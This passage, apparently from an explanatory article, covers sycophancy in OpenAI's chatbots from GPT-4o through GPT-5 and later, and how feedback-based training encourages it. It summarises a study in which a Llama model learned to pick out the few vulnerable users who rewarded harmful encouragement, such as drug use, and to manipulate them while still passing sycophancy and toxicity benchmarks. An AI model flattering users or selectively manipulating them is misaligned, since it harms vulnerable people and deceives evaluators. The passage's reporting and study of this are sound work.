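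OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could help only if it measures satisfaction by something other than return visits. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The users who tried the April version also came back more often, so rewarding return visits might have encouraged the same sycophancy.

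Tests for sycophancy can miss problems as well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small Llama model trained on thumbs ratings from simulated users who discussed personal problems. Only 2% of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no worse than before training. Real users may be harder to tell apart, but an A/B test average or a general benchmark would probably miss harm confined to so few people.

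### After GPT-4o

OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. These figures show that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy, but not how much of the improvement came from changing how it used feedback. OpenAI still trained at least one part of the system on user signals, the router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a message.

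Many users did not welcome the change. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), people who had become attached to GPT-4o complained about GPT-5's manner, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. Some of them may have come to like a warm chatbot by using GPT-4o, and others may have wanted one all along. Either way, the people who complained in April and those who complained in August wanted different things, so no single default could have suited both groups. OpenAI later let users choose between personalities, and it has since retired GPT-4o. It was still adjusting the default in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 to give shorter, less flattering answers to free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan.
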